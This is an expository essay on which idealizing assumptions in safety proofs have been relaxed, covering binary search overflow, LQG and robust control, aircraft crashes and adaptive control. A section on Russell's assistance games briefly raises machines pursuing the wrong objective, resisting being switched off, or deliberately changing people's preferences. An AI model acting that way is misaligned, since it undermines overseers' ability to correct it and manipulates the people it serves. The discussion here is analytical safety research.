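# Which idealizing assumptions in safety proofs have been relaxed successfully

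## What a safety proof assumes, and when an assumption has been relaxed

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will behave acceptably in every case the argument covers. Aerospace engineers use such proofs for autopilots, cryptographers for encryption schemes, and programmers for software that must not crash. These proofs all have the form "if A holds, then G holds", where A is everything the proof assumes about the system and its surroundings, and G is the safety property it guarantees.

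Some of the assumptions in A are true, and others are idealizations. An idealizing assumption is a premise known not to be exactly true of any real system, such as that a motor responds precisely as its equations predict or that a computer can store a number of any size. The proof remains valid when such a premise is false, but it no longer applies to the real system, which may still be safe even though nobody has shown that it is.

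Relaxing an assumption A means replacing it with a weaker assumption A′ that more real systems satisfy, and then proving the guarantee G, or something close to it, from A′. The attempt can fail. A single counterexample, a case that satisfies A′ but violates G, shows that G does not follow from A′.

### A worked example: binary search

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The program marks the ends of that range with two positions, low and high, and checks the entry at the middle position, mid. If that entry is too small, all earlier entries are too small as well because the list is sorted, so the program sets low to mid + 1. If the entry is too large, the program sets high to mid − 1. The search ends when the program finds the value or when low passes high, which means the value is absent.

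The proof of correctness has two parts. First, if the wanted value is in the list, it always lies between low and high, because they bracket the whole list at the start and each step discards only entries that cannot be the right one. Second, the search must end, because each step discards at least the entry at mid. Both parts depend on mid lying between low and high. Textbook programs computed mid as (low + high)/2, rounded down, and the rounded-down average of two whole numbers lies between them. So G follows from the assumption A that every addition gives the exact sum.

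On a 32-bit machine, A is false because an ordinary signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the part of the list still to search runs from position 1,500,000,000 to 1,600,000,000. Both numbers are within the limit, but their sum, 3,100,000,000, exceeds it and on most machines wraps round to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, which is not a valid list position.

A′ is then the weaker assumption that arithmetic gives the exact result whenever that result fits in 32 bits. The old program fails under A′, as the example shows, but writing the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2 fixes it. The difference high − low is never negative and never larger than high, so it fits. Adding half of it to low gives a number no larger than high, so that fits too. Mid therefore lies between low and high as before, and the rest of the proof holds unchanged. In the example, mid is now 1,550,000,000.

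In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported this bug in the binary search of Java's standard library, which Bloch had written, and in the version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in the book *Programming Pearls*. The Java code had been in use for about nine years before the bug broke someone's program. It took that long because, in a search of a whole list, the sum cannot overflow until the list has more than about a billion entries. Lists of that size were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

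Bentley himself had called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and listed word overflow among the errors it had not ruled out, according to Bertrand Meyer's account in Communications of the ACM. He had named the assumption but evidently not checked it. Bloch's first fix for the C language was also flawed. It added two signed numbers and relied on what happens when they overflow, and in 2008 a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves that result undefined. The corrected line converts both numbers to unsigned form before adding them.

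The repaired midpoint now has a machine-checked proof. Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, wrote both versions in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its stated conditions for all inputs. The verifier rejected the old midpoint because of the overflow and accepted the new one, given a list whose length fits in 32 bits. Dafny's ordinary integers are unbounded, so the old formula would have passed again if Dasdan had not added a line requiring the intermediate value to stay in range.

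Other verified programs have had the same problem as binary search. *Automated Verification of Integer Overflow* (Sharma, 2019) added overflow checks to an existing verifier and ran it on 106 programs, about 14,000 lines in total, that had already passed automated verification. It reported 43 overflows, with one false alarm. Two collections with a total of 21 programs accounted for 34 of the overflows, and most of the 106 programs were research benchmarks, so the rate says little about software in general. The result does show that a whole community of verifiers had been assuming that integers don't overflow.

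### Four outcomes and three tests

Relaxing an assumption can end in four ways, and binary search on a 32-bit machine happens to illustrate each of them.

| Outcome | What it means | In binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same guarantee holds under the weaker assumption | The midpoint becomes low + (high − low)/2 |
| Kept at a price | The same guarantee holds, at a cost in performance, effort or extra equipment | Python keeps the old formula and uses integers that grow as needed, which makes arithmetic slower |
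| Replaced | A weaker guarantee holds | The old formula in Java gives the right answer or stops with an error |
| Lost | No useful guarantee holds | The old formula in C has unpredictable results on very long lists |

In the Java entry, an overflowing sum of two positions always wraps to a negative number, and reading a list at a negative position raises an error. The old program can therefore crash on a long list, but it cannot return a wrong answer. That may be good enough for a payroll system but would not be for a flight computer, so whether a replacement is acceptable usually depends on the use.

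Python's software meets the proof's demands on arithmetic until memory runs out, so its designers did not have to weaken them. Much of engineering practice consists of using extra resources or effort to make an assumption nearly true. Sharma's checker adds work before the program runs, increasing total verification time by about a fifth, from 329 to 394 seconds.

A relaxation has succeeded when it passes three tests:

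- a theorem exists under the weaker assumption;
- what the theorem guarantees is still useful;
- built systems bear it out.

The second test is needed because a theorem can be true but useless. For example, a proof that a system fails with probability at most 1.3 is correct but useless to an engineer, because no probability exceeds 1. The third test is needed because A′ is usually also an idealization, though a milder one, and experience with real systems is the main way to find out whether the remaining idealization matters.

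Repaired binary search easily passes the first two tests. The evidence on the third is weaker than the amount of testing suggests. Dasdan ran more than 9,500 tests, but in Python, where this overflow cannot occur, and the timing runs in C used lists of a million entries, which are far too short to trigger it. Better evidence is that OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, now ships an overflow-safe midpoint in its library.

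### Four fields with a record

Control theory deals with machines that correct themselves, such as autopilots and thermostats. The physical system being controlled is called the plant. A controller measures what the plant is doing and uses the measurement to compute the next command, which is called feedback. The usual guarantee is stability, which means that after a disturbance the plant settles back towards its intended state instead of moving further away. The dangers are outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and errors in the model, the equations the designer used to describe the plant. A stability margin is how far the plant may differ from its model before the controlled system becomes unstable.

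In cryptography, the danger is an attacker who reads messages, tries to forge them, picks inputs to cause trouble and keeps trying. The guarantee is that the attacker will learn nothing secret or will fail to pass off a forgery. Most of these proofs are security reductions, which show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. The hardness of that problem remains an assumption. Many proofs also replace the real hash function, a short program that reduces a message to a fixed-length fingerprint, with a random oracle. This is an imaginary public function whose every output is chosen at random.

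Formal verification protects against programmers' mistakes by proving that a program meets its specification, a mathematical statement of what it must do, on every possible input. The trusted base is everything assumed correct without proof, typically the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions), the hardware, and the specification itself. Binary search is a toy example of a verified program, and seL4, the core of an operating system, is a famous large one.

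Assistance games are by far the youngest of the four. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant share one payoff that only the human knows at the start. The human knows it only in the sense of acting on preferences that he or she may be unable to write down. The assistant starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible human preferences before it observes anything, and updates them as it watches the human act. The danger is that a capable machine will pursue the wrong objective. The guarantee of most interest is deference, which means that the assistant chooses to wait for the human's decision, including a decision to switch it off. Misspecification is an error in the assistant's model of people or the world that its own learning cannot correct.

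### Violations with and without a number

Some idealizing assumptions fail by an amount that engineers can measure. A control engineer can test a motor and find that its response stays within, for example, 10 percent of the model's prediction. A cryptographer can define how far a faulty source of random bits is from a perfect one. In such cases, a relaxed theorem can show that if the violation is no larger than ε, the guarantee holds with a loss of at most f(ε), where f is a function given in the proof. Whoever builds the system can then measure ε, calculate the maximum loss, and decide whether to accept it or pay for a better component. Binary search is a crude example, since the old midpoint calculation is safe on lists of up to 1,073,741,824 entries and the length of a list is easy to check.

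For other assumptions, there is no agreed measure of how badly they fail. A real hash function is a fixed, public program with nothing random in it, so it makes little sense to call it 10 percent away from a random oracle. There is also no agreed measure of how far people's choices depart from their preferences. Psychologists and economists have many models of human error, and one can measure distance within any of them, but the models disagree and no one knows which to use for a given person at a given time. Without a number for the size of the violation, a theorem can't include it as an ε. Researchers can only prove results for particular kinds of violation one at a time, and learn about the rest from failures and attacks.

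### What "provably beneficial" means

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case for building AI on guarantees of this kind. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) asks for a formally defined problem such that, however well a machine solves it, people are sure to be happy with the result. *How to make AI that works, for us*, in Science Focus, expresses the same idea by saying that a machine is more beneficial the more likely its actions are to bring about what people want.

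Russell's earlier essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives a sharper definition. A robot is provably beneficial when the human's expected reward is higher with the robot available than without it, whatever the human's actual preferences are. Because the definition concerns expected reward, such a robot may still do harm on a particular occasion. It also only has to be better than having no robot, so it may fall short of the best possible behavior.

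In the proposed approach, called assistance games, the machine's only purpose is to realize human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from people's choices. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off-switch alone, since a human reaching for the switch gives it information about what humans want. Russell rejects the separate goal of perfect alignment. According to a news report, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called building machines that know exactly what people want unattainable.

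Russell's essay offers its guarantee for "simple cases" and under "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". It also lists ways these idealizing assumptions fail: people are inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in how much they can compute, and they differ in what they value. The 2024 talk adds that preferences change and that machines might change them on purpose.

The website If Anyone Builds It warns about advanced AI but does not call for proofs of safety. Its page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no, because a proof applies to the real world only as far as its assumptions about how the world works are right. Its example is rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. A proof about ideal transistors may show that a program can never alter a certain memory cell, but rapid writing to the cells on either side can disturb that cell electrically and change its contents. The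 point is correct, and rowhammer is a hardware version of the binary search bug. The objection is strongest for assumptions that nobody has noticed. Once someone has noticed an assumption, the guarantee may or may not survive without it, and in the case of binary search it did.

Others think the older fields give grounds for optimism. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit founded by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, takes cryptography as its model. Cryptographers spent a long time patching broken ciphers before they wrote down exact definitions of security and found schemes that met them under explicit assumptions. RESI hopes to do the same for superintelligent AI and calls this a bet.

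## Control theory from 1964 to the 1990s and the exact model

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for designing feedback controllers, rests on two idealizing assumptions. The first is that the designer has an exact linear model of the plant, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the plant's state (a list of numbers such as an aircraft's angles and speeds), u is the command, and A and B are known matrices. The second is that sensors measure the whole state at every moment without error. The designer chooses how heavily to penalize deviations and control effort, and the method yields the feedback rule u = −Kx with the lowest total penalty.

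A plant with a single state illustrates this. Take dx/dt = x + u, where any deviation x grows if u stays at zero. If the designer penalizes deviation by qx² and effort by u², the optimal rule is u = −kx with k = 1 + √(1 + q), so k is never below 2. Suppose the motor delivers m times the command. The deviation then follows dx/dt = (1 − mk)x and dies away whenever m exceeds 1/k. Since k is at least 2, any m above 1/2 is safe, with no upper limit, even though the designer assumed an exact model, in which m = 1.

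### The regulator's guaranteed margins

Rudolf Kalman proved the general result in 1964. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace the regulator's robustness to an inequality in Kalman's paper, |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1. L(jω) is a complex number that describes how one trip around the loop changes the size and timing of a sine wave of frequency ω. If L(jω) equals −1, the wave returns unchanged, because the feedback rule contributes another minus sign. The wave then sustains itself, which puts the system on the border of instability.

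Kalman's inequality keeps L at least a distance of 1 from −1, so on the negative real axis L never lies between −2 and 0. The system therefore stays stable if the loop gain rises by any amount or falls by less than half from its modelled value, because neither change can bring L to −1. Where L has size 1, the points 0, −1 and L form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third at least as long, so the angle between L and −1 is at least 60 degrees. The system can therefore also tolerate a phase shift, which is in effect a delay, of up to 60 degrees before it becomes unstable.

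*Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to plants with several inputs, and to model errors that vary over time or depend on the size of the signal. This relaxed the exact-model assumption without weakening the guarantee or giving up anything else. Flight control engineers still value the guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR design with a rival method whose margins were just as large at the condition analyzed, and favors LQR because its margins hold at every flight condition a production design covers.

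The margins depend on continuous control. A digital controller measures and acts only at intervals, so it can't correct a deviation between samples. Suppose a deviation x doubles between samples unless the controller acts, so that the next deviation is 2x + u, where u is the control input. The stabilizing rule with the least effort is u = −1.5x, which halves the deviation at each step. With a motor factor m, each step multiplies the deviation by 2 − 1.5m, and the loop is stable only for m between 2/3 and 2. Faster sampling widens this range towards the continuous-control limits of 1/2 and infinity, while slower sampling narrows it around 1.

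### Doyle's counterexample

Full measurement is usually the less realistic of the two assumptions. An aircraft has no sensor for some of its states, and the sensors it has are noisy. Engineers therefore add a Kalman filter, a program that estimates the state by running a copy of the model alongside the plant. It compares the predicted measurement with the actual one and corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference. Feeding this estimate into the LQR rule gives linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, LQG is optimal and the loop is stable.

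Researchers in the 1970s did not know whether LQG regulators kept any of the guaranteed margins of LQR. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that they have no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's plant has two states, of which the sensor sees only the first:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
- measurement y = x₁ + v

The disturbance w has strength σ, and the sensor noise v has strength 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal command u is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the measurement error, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 2 + √64 = 10.

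Now let the motor deliver m times the command while the filter still assumes m = 1. The behavior of the whole loop depends on the roots of a polynomial:

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + [16 + 200(m − 1)]s + [1 + 100(1 − m)]

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The coefficient of s is positive only if m is above 0.92, and the constant term only if m is below 1.01. Doyle presents these two conditions as necessary. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, which is the complete test for stability, raises the lower limit to 0.93. A motor that is just over 1 percent too strong therefore makes the loop unstable. If sensors measured both states, the same feedback rule would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.2.

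The reason is that the filter calculates its estimate from the command the plant was supposed to receive. An error in the motor's strength makes the estimate wrong, the controller acts on it, and the product of the two gains, 10 × 10 = 100, multiplies the error. Larger weights increase the product and can make the safe range arbitrarily narrow. Smaller weights help very little, because the product only falls to 16 as q and σ approach zero, so the upper limit never rises above 1.0625. Doyle pointed out that engineers had been increasing these weights as a rule of thumb for reducing sensitivity to errors, and that stable plants can also have vanishingly small margins.

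The counterexample shows that no single margin holds for all LQG controllers, though a particular controller may still be robust. Each one tolerates some error in the model, and *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a formula for how much, which depends on the plant and weights. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as their classical predecessors did.

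Doyle also suggested a remedy, designing the filter for fictitious noise. In the example, tuning the filter for a disturbance of strength 100 million that enters only where the command does widens the safe range for m to between about 0.22 and 8. The filter's two correction gains rise from 10 each to about 143 and 10,142, so it is no longer optimal for the real noise and passes much more sensor noise on to the motor. In exchange, this method, called loop transfer recovery, restores the guaranteed margins, though not fully for some plants, such as those that first move the wrong way after a command. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), control theorists generally consider this work on restoring the margins the origin of robust control theory.

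### Model error as an unknown of bounded size

Robust control includes the model's error in the theorem. The designer writes the real plant as the model multiplied by (1 + Δ), where Δ is an unknown stable system whose size is below some bound. The controller has to stabilize the plant for every such Δ. The size of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, which for a linear system is its peak gain over all frequencies. Δ can also be added to the model instead, and *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) sets out both versions.

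The main tool is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966. Under this theorem, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their sizes is below 1. To apply the theorem, the designer treats Δ as one system and the model together with its controller as the other.

Suppose the rest of the loop, as seen by the error Δ, has a peak gain of 4. If Δ has size 0.2, a signal shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size on each trip around the loop, so a signal of size 1 can build up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The same argument covers any stable error smaller than 0.25. It fails at 0.25 because some Δ of that size returns a wave at the peak frequency at full strength and in step with itself. So 0.25 is the true limit if the designer knows only the size of the error.

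In Doyle's example, the gain acting on an error in the motor's strength peaks at 100, so the theorem allows errors below 1 percent, which agrees with the upper limit of 1.01. LQG produced this peak because it minimizes an average over all frequencies, to which a high but narrow peak adds little.

H-infinity design minimizes the peak. John Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis made it practical in 1989. The designer chooses a target for the peak, γ, and solves two Riccati equations, the kind of matrix equation LQG already uses. If both have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the product of the solutions is below γ², explicit formulas give a controller that meets the target and is no more complicated than the model. The designer then lowers γ and repeats until the test fails.

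MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, used an H-infinity bound to design controllers for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned in LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. Each LIGO detector has more than 300 controllers, and their noise limits what it can detect at low frequencies. Without the bound, optimal controllers tended to be so close to instability that a small change in the instrument would make the loop unstable. Adding the bound gave controllers with acceptable stability margins that the designer can adjust, similar in shape to the ones LIGO's engineers design by hand.

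Treating all errors as one unknown ignores anything the designer knows about where they can occur. In a plant with two uncertain parts, for example, a signal leaving the first part might reach the second ten times larger, and a signal leaving the second might return to the first at a tenth of its size. The peak gain is 10, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. But a signal can sustain itself only by passing through both parts, and the gains of 10 and 0.1 cancel over a full round trip, so the loop is stable as long as both errors are below 1.

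Doyle introduced the structured singular value in 1982 to take the error's known structure into account. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that fits that structure and destabilizes the loop. In the example it is 1, whereas the peak gain was 10, so the permitted error is ten times larger.

This accuracy requires more computation. Richard Braatz and colleagues proved in 1994 that calculating the structured singular value is NP-hard in general, which means that the running time of every known exact method can grow very rapidly with the number of uncertain parts. Engineers calculate upper and lower bounds instead. An upper bound is enough for a guarantee, but a loose one makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

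Caution also reduces performance, since a controller that has to work for every plant in a set usually responds less sharply than one tuned to the actual plant. Even in Doyle's example, the small-gain test allows an error of only 1 percent either way, although the motor can safely be almost 7 percent too weak. The guarantee holds only if the bound on Δ is correct, and that bound has to come from tests of the hardware. Some proposals for advanced AI adopt the idea of proving safety for a whole set of models, but such a bound is much harder to establish for AI.

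### Limits that no controller escapes

Worst-case design finds the best controller for a set of plants, but that controller may still be poor. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems lack robustness under every controller. The oldest result of this kind comes from Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs.

It concerns the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L). At frequencies where the size of S is below 1, feedback reduces the effect of disturbances, and where it is above 1, feedback makes them worse. Bode's integral is

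∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (the sum of the plant's unstable growth rates)

For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero, so every improvement at some frequencies is matched by an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable plant the deterioration outweighs the improvement. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can only move dirt from one place to another.

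This result differs from Kalman's inequality, which implies that the size of S never exceeds 1, because the two rest on different assumptions about high frequencies. Bode's integral, in this form, applies when the loop gain falls off quickly at high frequencies, as it does with any real motor or structure. The LQR proof assumes that the plant follows its model at every frequency. A real unstable plant therefore cannot achieve the full LQR margins, and the practical question is how close a design can get.

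In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) works this out for the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without control, its pitch could diverge at a rate of 6 per second, about as fast as a one-foot stick balanced on a hand falls over. Stein estimated that the hardware followed its model up to 40 radians per second, and assumed that the aircraft needed good control up to 3 radians per second. If the designer spreads the deterioration as evenly as possible, the peak of S is at least e^((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.7. The corresponding controller had a phase margin of 35 degrees, while the military specification required 45.

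Several design teams had argued for years about why none of them could meet the specification. The X-29 flew with an exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. The margins engineers measured in flight closely matched Stein's calculated curve.

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, NASA's Grauer (2025) repeated the calculation with detailed models of the aircraft. He found a phase margin of about 35 degrees in the most unstable conditions, and 40 radians per second was a suitable value for the bandwidth. Stein had attributed this bandwidth to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computer, but Grauer traced it to the actuators and to the control law, which had raised it from about 25 radians per second. The limit therefore depends partly on the design. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, NASA's quiet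 supersonic aircraft, it gave useful insight but was too imprecise to set design limits, because the integral is exact but the bandwidth that the engineer puts into it is uncertain.

### The Gripen crashes

Linear models also assume that an actuator can deliver any command, however large or fast. This may not matter much for a stable plant, but for an unstable one, actuator limits reduce a guarantee of stability everywhere to a guarantee of stability near the intended state. For example, suppose u must stay between −1 and 1 in the one-state plant dx/dt = x + u. Once x exceeds 1, it keeps growing whatever the controller does.

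The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable, and it crashed twice during its development. The first crash happened on landing in February 1989. Stein reports that investigators attributed it to unstable oscillations in which the actuators had reached their limits, and that Saab redesigned the control laws. The second crash, with the same pilot, happened in August 1993 during a display over central Stockholm.

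*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), reconstructs the second crash from recorded flight data. The pilot rolled out of a slow turn with a stick movement that briefly reached full deflection. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed and fell behind his commands. As the delay grew, his corrections took effect too late and made the oscillation worse. Within about two and a half seconds, the pitching was beyond control. The aircraft stalled at low altitude, the pilot ejected, and the aircraft crashed on an island in the city. Nobody died, but one bystander spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

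Developers had already found that the aircraft could stall in this way. They judged the margin sufficient because they assumed that pilots would not steer like that, so the flight manual did not mention the risk. SHK considered this judgement reasonable but thought that existing knowledge of such oscillations called for a deeper analysis. No theorem or measured bound supported the assumption about pilots, and simulator tests made it look more reliable than it was because pilots moved the stick less in simulators than in real flight.

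*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) describes a remedy by Saab engineers in which software limits the speed of the commands before the hydraulics reach their own limit. A feedback path inside the limiter compensates for most of the delay that such a limit causes. The paper reports drastically better stability margins and a weaker tendency to oscillate. The control surfaces move no faster than before, so stability still holds only within a region, but the region is larger and the aircraft leaves it less abruptly.

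### Errors in the controller itself

A robust design allows for errors in the plant model but usually assumes that the controller is implemented exactly as calculated. Real controllers have rounded coefficients and imperfect components. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples of controllers that became unstable after extremely small changes to their coefficients. These controllers came from several standard methods, including H-infinity design and design with the structured singular value.

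Doyle's example shows how this can happen. The factor m could describe the controller's output amplifier instead of the motor, and then a controller whose gain is just over 1 percent too high destabilizes the loop. Keel and Bhattacharyya likewise observed that fragile controllers usually have extremely poor gain and phase margins. The methods optimized the criteria the designer specified, which in these examples did not include tolerance to errors in the controller.

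Pertti Mäkilä replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) that the problem was well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that a different optimization criterion or a different way of implementing the controller would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points. Mäkilä was right at least that the problem can be fixed in many cases, because some H-infinity controllers are close to optimal and not fragile. But a designer has to look for them, and the 1997 examples show that a designer cannot tell from a theorem about plant errors when one is needed.

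Researchers have since treated errors in the controller like errors in the plant, as unknowns of bounded size. In *Robust non-fragile LQ controllers*, Abdallah, Famularo and colleagues (2000) designed linear quadratic controllers that allow for variations in their own gains. They also found a special case that reduces to convex optimization, which computers solve efficiently. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (2025) defines a measure of fragility for controllers that are computed directly from measurements of a plant whose equations are unknown.

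## Adaptive and learned control from 1980 and the unknown system

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, so it can start with much less knowledge of the plant than a robust controller, whose settings are fixed. Aerospace engineers wanted adaptive controllers in the 1950s because a fast aircraft behaves very differently at different speeds and altitudes.

The first adaptive controllers came without proofs. The MIT rule of 1958 moved each setting in the direction that reduced the current squared error, and it could make the loop unstable when a change took effect late. *Adaptive Control* (2018), a set of lecture slides, calls this period "the brave era", when engineers built an idea and flew it. The slides list the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in November 1967 among the era's disasters.

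### The proofs of around 1980

The idea behind the later proofs fits in a one-state plant, dx/dt = ax + u, where the designer does not know a. The controller applies u = −kx and raises k at the rate x². Now consider the quantity

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2

The rate of change of V is (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x², which equals −x². V therefore never rises, so x and k stay bounded, and x must approach zero because V cannot fall below zero. A function like V is called a Lyapunov function. The controller does not use the unknown a, which is needed only for the proof.

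If a is 1 and the plant starts at x = 1 with k = 0, x first grows to about 1.41 and then shrinks to zero, while k levels off at about 2.41. The final k depends on the starting state. The controller stabilizes the plant without determining a. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) stress in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that this is true of adaptive control in general.

By 1980 several groups, among them Narendra, Lin and Valavani, and Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, had proved similar results for linear plants with many states and a single measured output. Every signal stays bounded, and the output converges to that of a reference model, which describes how the designer wants the plant to respond. The proofs rest on five assumptions:

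- **Order.** The designer knows the number of states or an upper bound on it, so that the controller has enough adjustable settings to match the reference model.
- **Relative degree.** The designer knows how many more poles than zeros the plant's transfer function has. This is roughly the number of integrations between command and output, and the adjustment rule has to allow for the lag they cause.
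- **Sign of the gain.** The designer knows which way a command pushes the plant. If the example were dx/dt = ax − u, the same rule would drive x away faster and faster.
- **Stable zeros.** The controller cancels the plant's zeros, and cancelling an unstable one would leave an internal signal growing unseen.
- **No unmodelled dynamics.** Apart from its unknown parameters, the plant has exactly the assumed form.

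Researchers have weakened each of the first four assumptions while keeping the guarantee. Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 how to do without knowing the sign, using a gain that swings between positive and negative with growing amplitude until the error dies away. Other designs require knowing the relative degree but not the order, and some handle unstable zeros. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, some of these extensions have drawbacks, such as very high gains that make the loop fragile, or much more computation.

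### The Rohrs counterexample

The fifth assumption is false of every physical plant. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein presented the consequences at a conference in 1982. The journal version is Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. In their simulations the designer believes that the plant is first-order, with the form 2/(s + 1), and wants it to respond like 3/(s + 3). The real plant is

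2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor is a pair of well-damped modes about 15 times faster than the first. It passes slow signals almost unchanged, so an engineer would hardly notice it in ordinary operation.

The controller computes u = k_r r + k_y y from the command r and the measured output y, and it adjusts both k_r and k_y. If the plant were first-order, any k_y below 0.5 would stabilize the loop. With the extra modes, stability depends on the roots of s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y, and the loop is stable only while k_y is also above about −17. The simulations started far inside this range, at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

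| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then unstable within about 560 seconds |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | slow drift, then unstable within about 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so corrections at that frequency reinforce the error. The slow drift has a different cause, which doesn't depend on a particular frequency. The adjustment rule multiplies the output error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. A disturbance adds the same sine wave to the error and the signal, and the square of a sine wave averages one half, so the total keeps growing.

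A constant command does not prevent this. The output settles at the commanded value whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. The ideal pair for the first-order model, 1.5 and −1, satisfies this equation, but so do 17.5 and −17. The settings can drift along this line while the output seems to have settled, until the loop becomes unstable. Filtering the disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that halving the disturbance that remains at the output makes the failure take four times as long.

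Karl Johan Åström objected to the inputs in a comment printed with the paper. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. A sine wave determines both, and if it is slow and large enough, the unmodelled modes cause no trouble. The first test in the table is also extreme, because its frequency is exactly where the plant reverses the signal, and Rohrs and colleagues chose the large amplitude so that the instability would appear in a reasonable simulation time.

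Åström's account explains the drift, but many real controllers hold a constant command for hours. He accepted that designers often cannot choose the command, and suggested that in those cases they monitor how informative it is, add small test signals, or switch the adaptation off. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms. He groups it with the MIT rule and other failures that theorists can now explain, and argues that engineers need both explanations and remedies before they can trust the technology. However, the guarantee no longer held for the 1980 algorithms as published.

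### Four repairs

Suppose the one-state plant has a = 1 and a constant push of 0.3, so that dx/dt = x + u + 0.3. Under the original rule, x never quite reaches zero, so k rises forever, roughly as the cube root of time. This would be harmless in a perfect one-state plant, but in a plant like Rohrs's, k would eventually pass the limit.

A dead zone stops the adjustment when the error is small. If k changes only while |x| exceeds 0.1, k stops at about 4 and x stays near 0.1. The designer needs to know roughly how large disturbances can be, because a disturbance of 3 would drive k to about 31.

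A leakage term pulls the setting k back towards zero, for example by changing k at the rate x² − 0.1k. Then k settles near 1.7 and x near 0.41, and the designer needs no bound on the disturbance. However, the error no longer vanishes even when there is no disturbance. In that case k falls until it just balances the plant's own growth, and x stays at about 0.32.

Projection confines the setting to a range that the designer believes contains a good value. With k limited to 5, x settles at 0.075. This works well if the range is right, but it requires some of the prior knowledge that adaptive control was meant to do without.

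For bounded disturbances, these three repairs generally guarantee that all signals stay bounded and that the error ends up roughly proportional to the disturbance. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original proofs, where the error vanishes, but most users can accept it because no real machine has zero error.

The fourth repair, persistent excitation, keeps the adjustment rule unchanged but requires the signals to vary enough, in every time window of some fixed length, to reveal each unknown parameter separately. The settings then converge to their correct values, and the loop can tolerate some disturbance and model error. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a theorem from 1986 under which the signals stay bounded if the excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. For some plants and disturbances, weaker excitation lets the settings grow without bound. Rohrs and colleagues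 warned that the tolerable model error may be extremely small and that the excitation has to be at low frequencies. The sine wave they used to destabilize the loop would count as persistent excitation under the usual definition.

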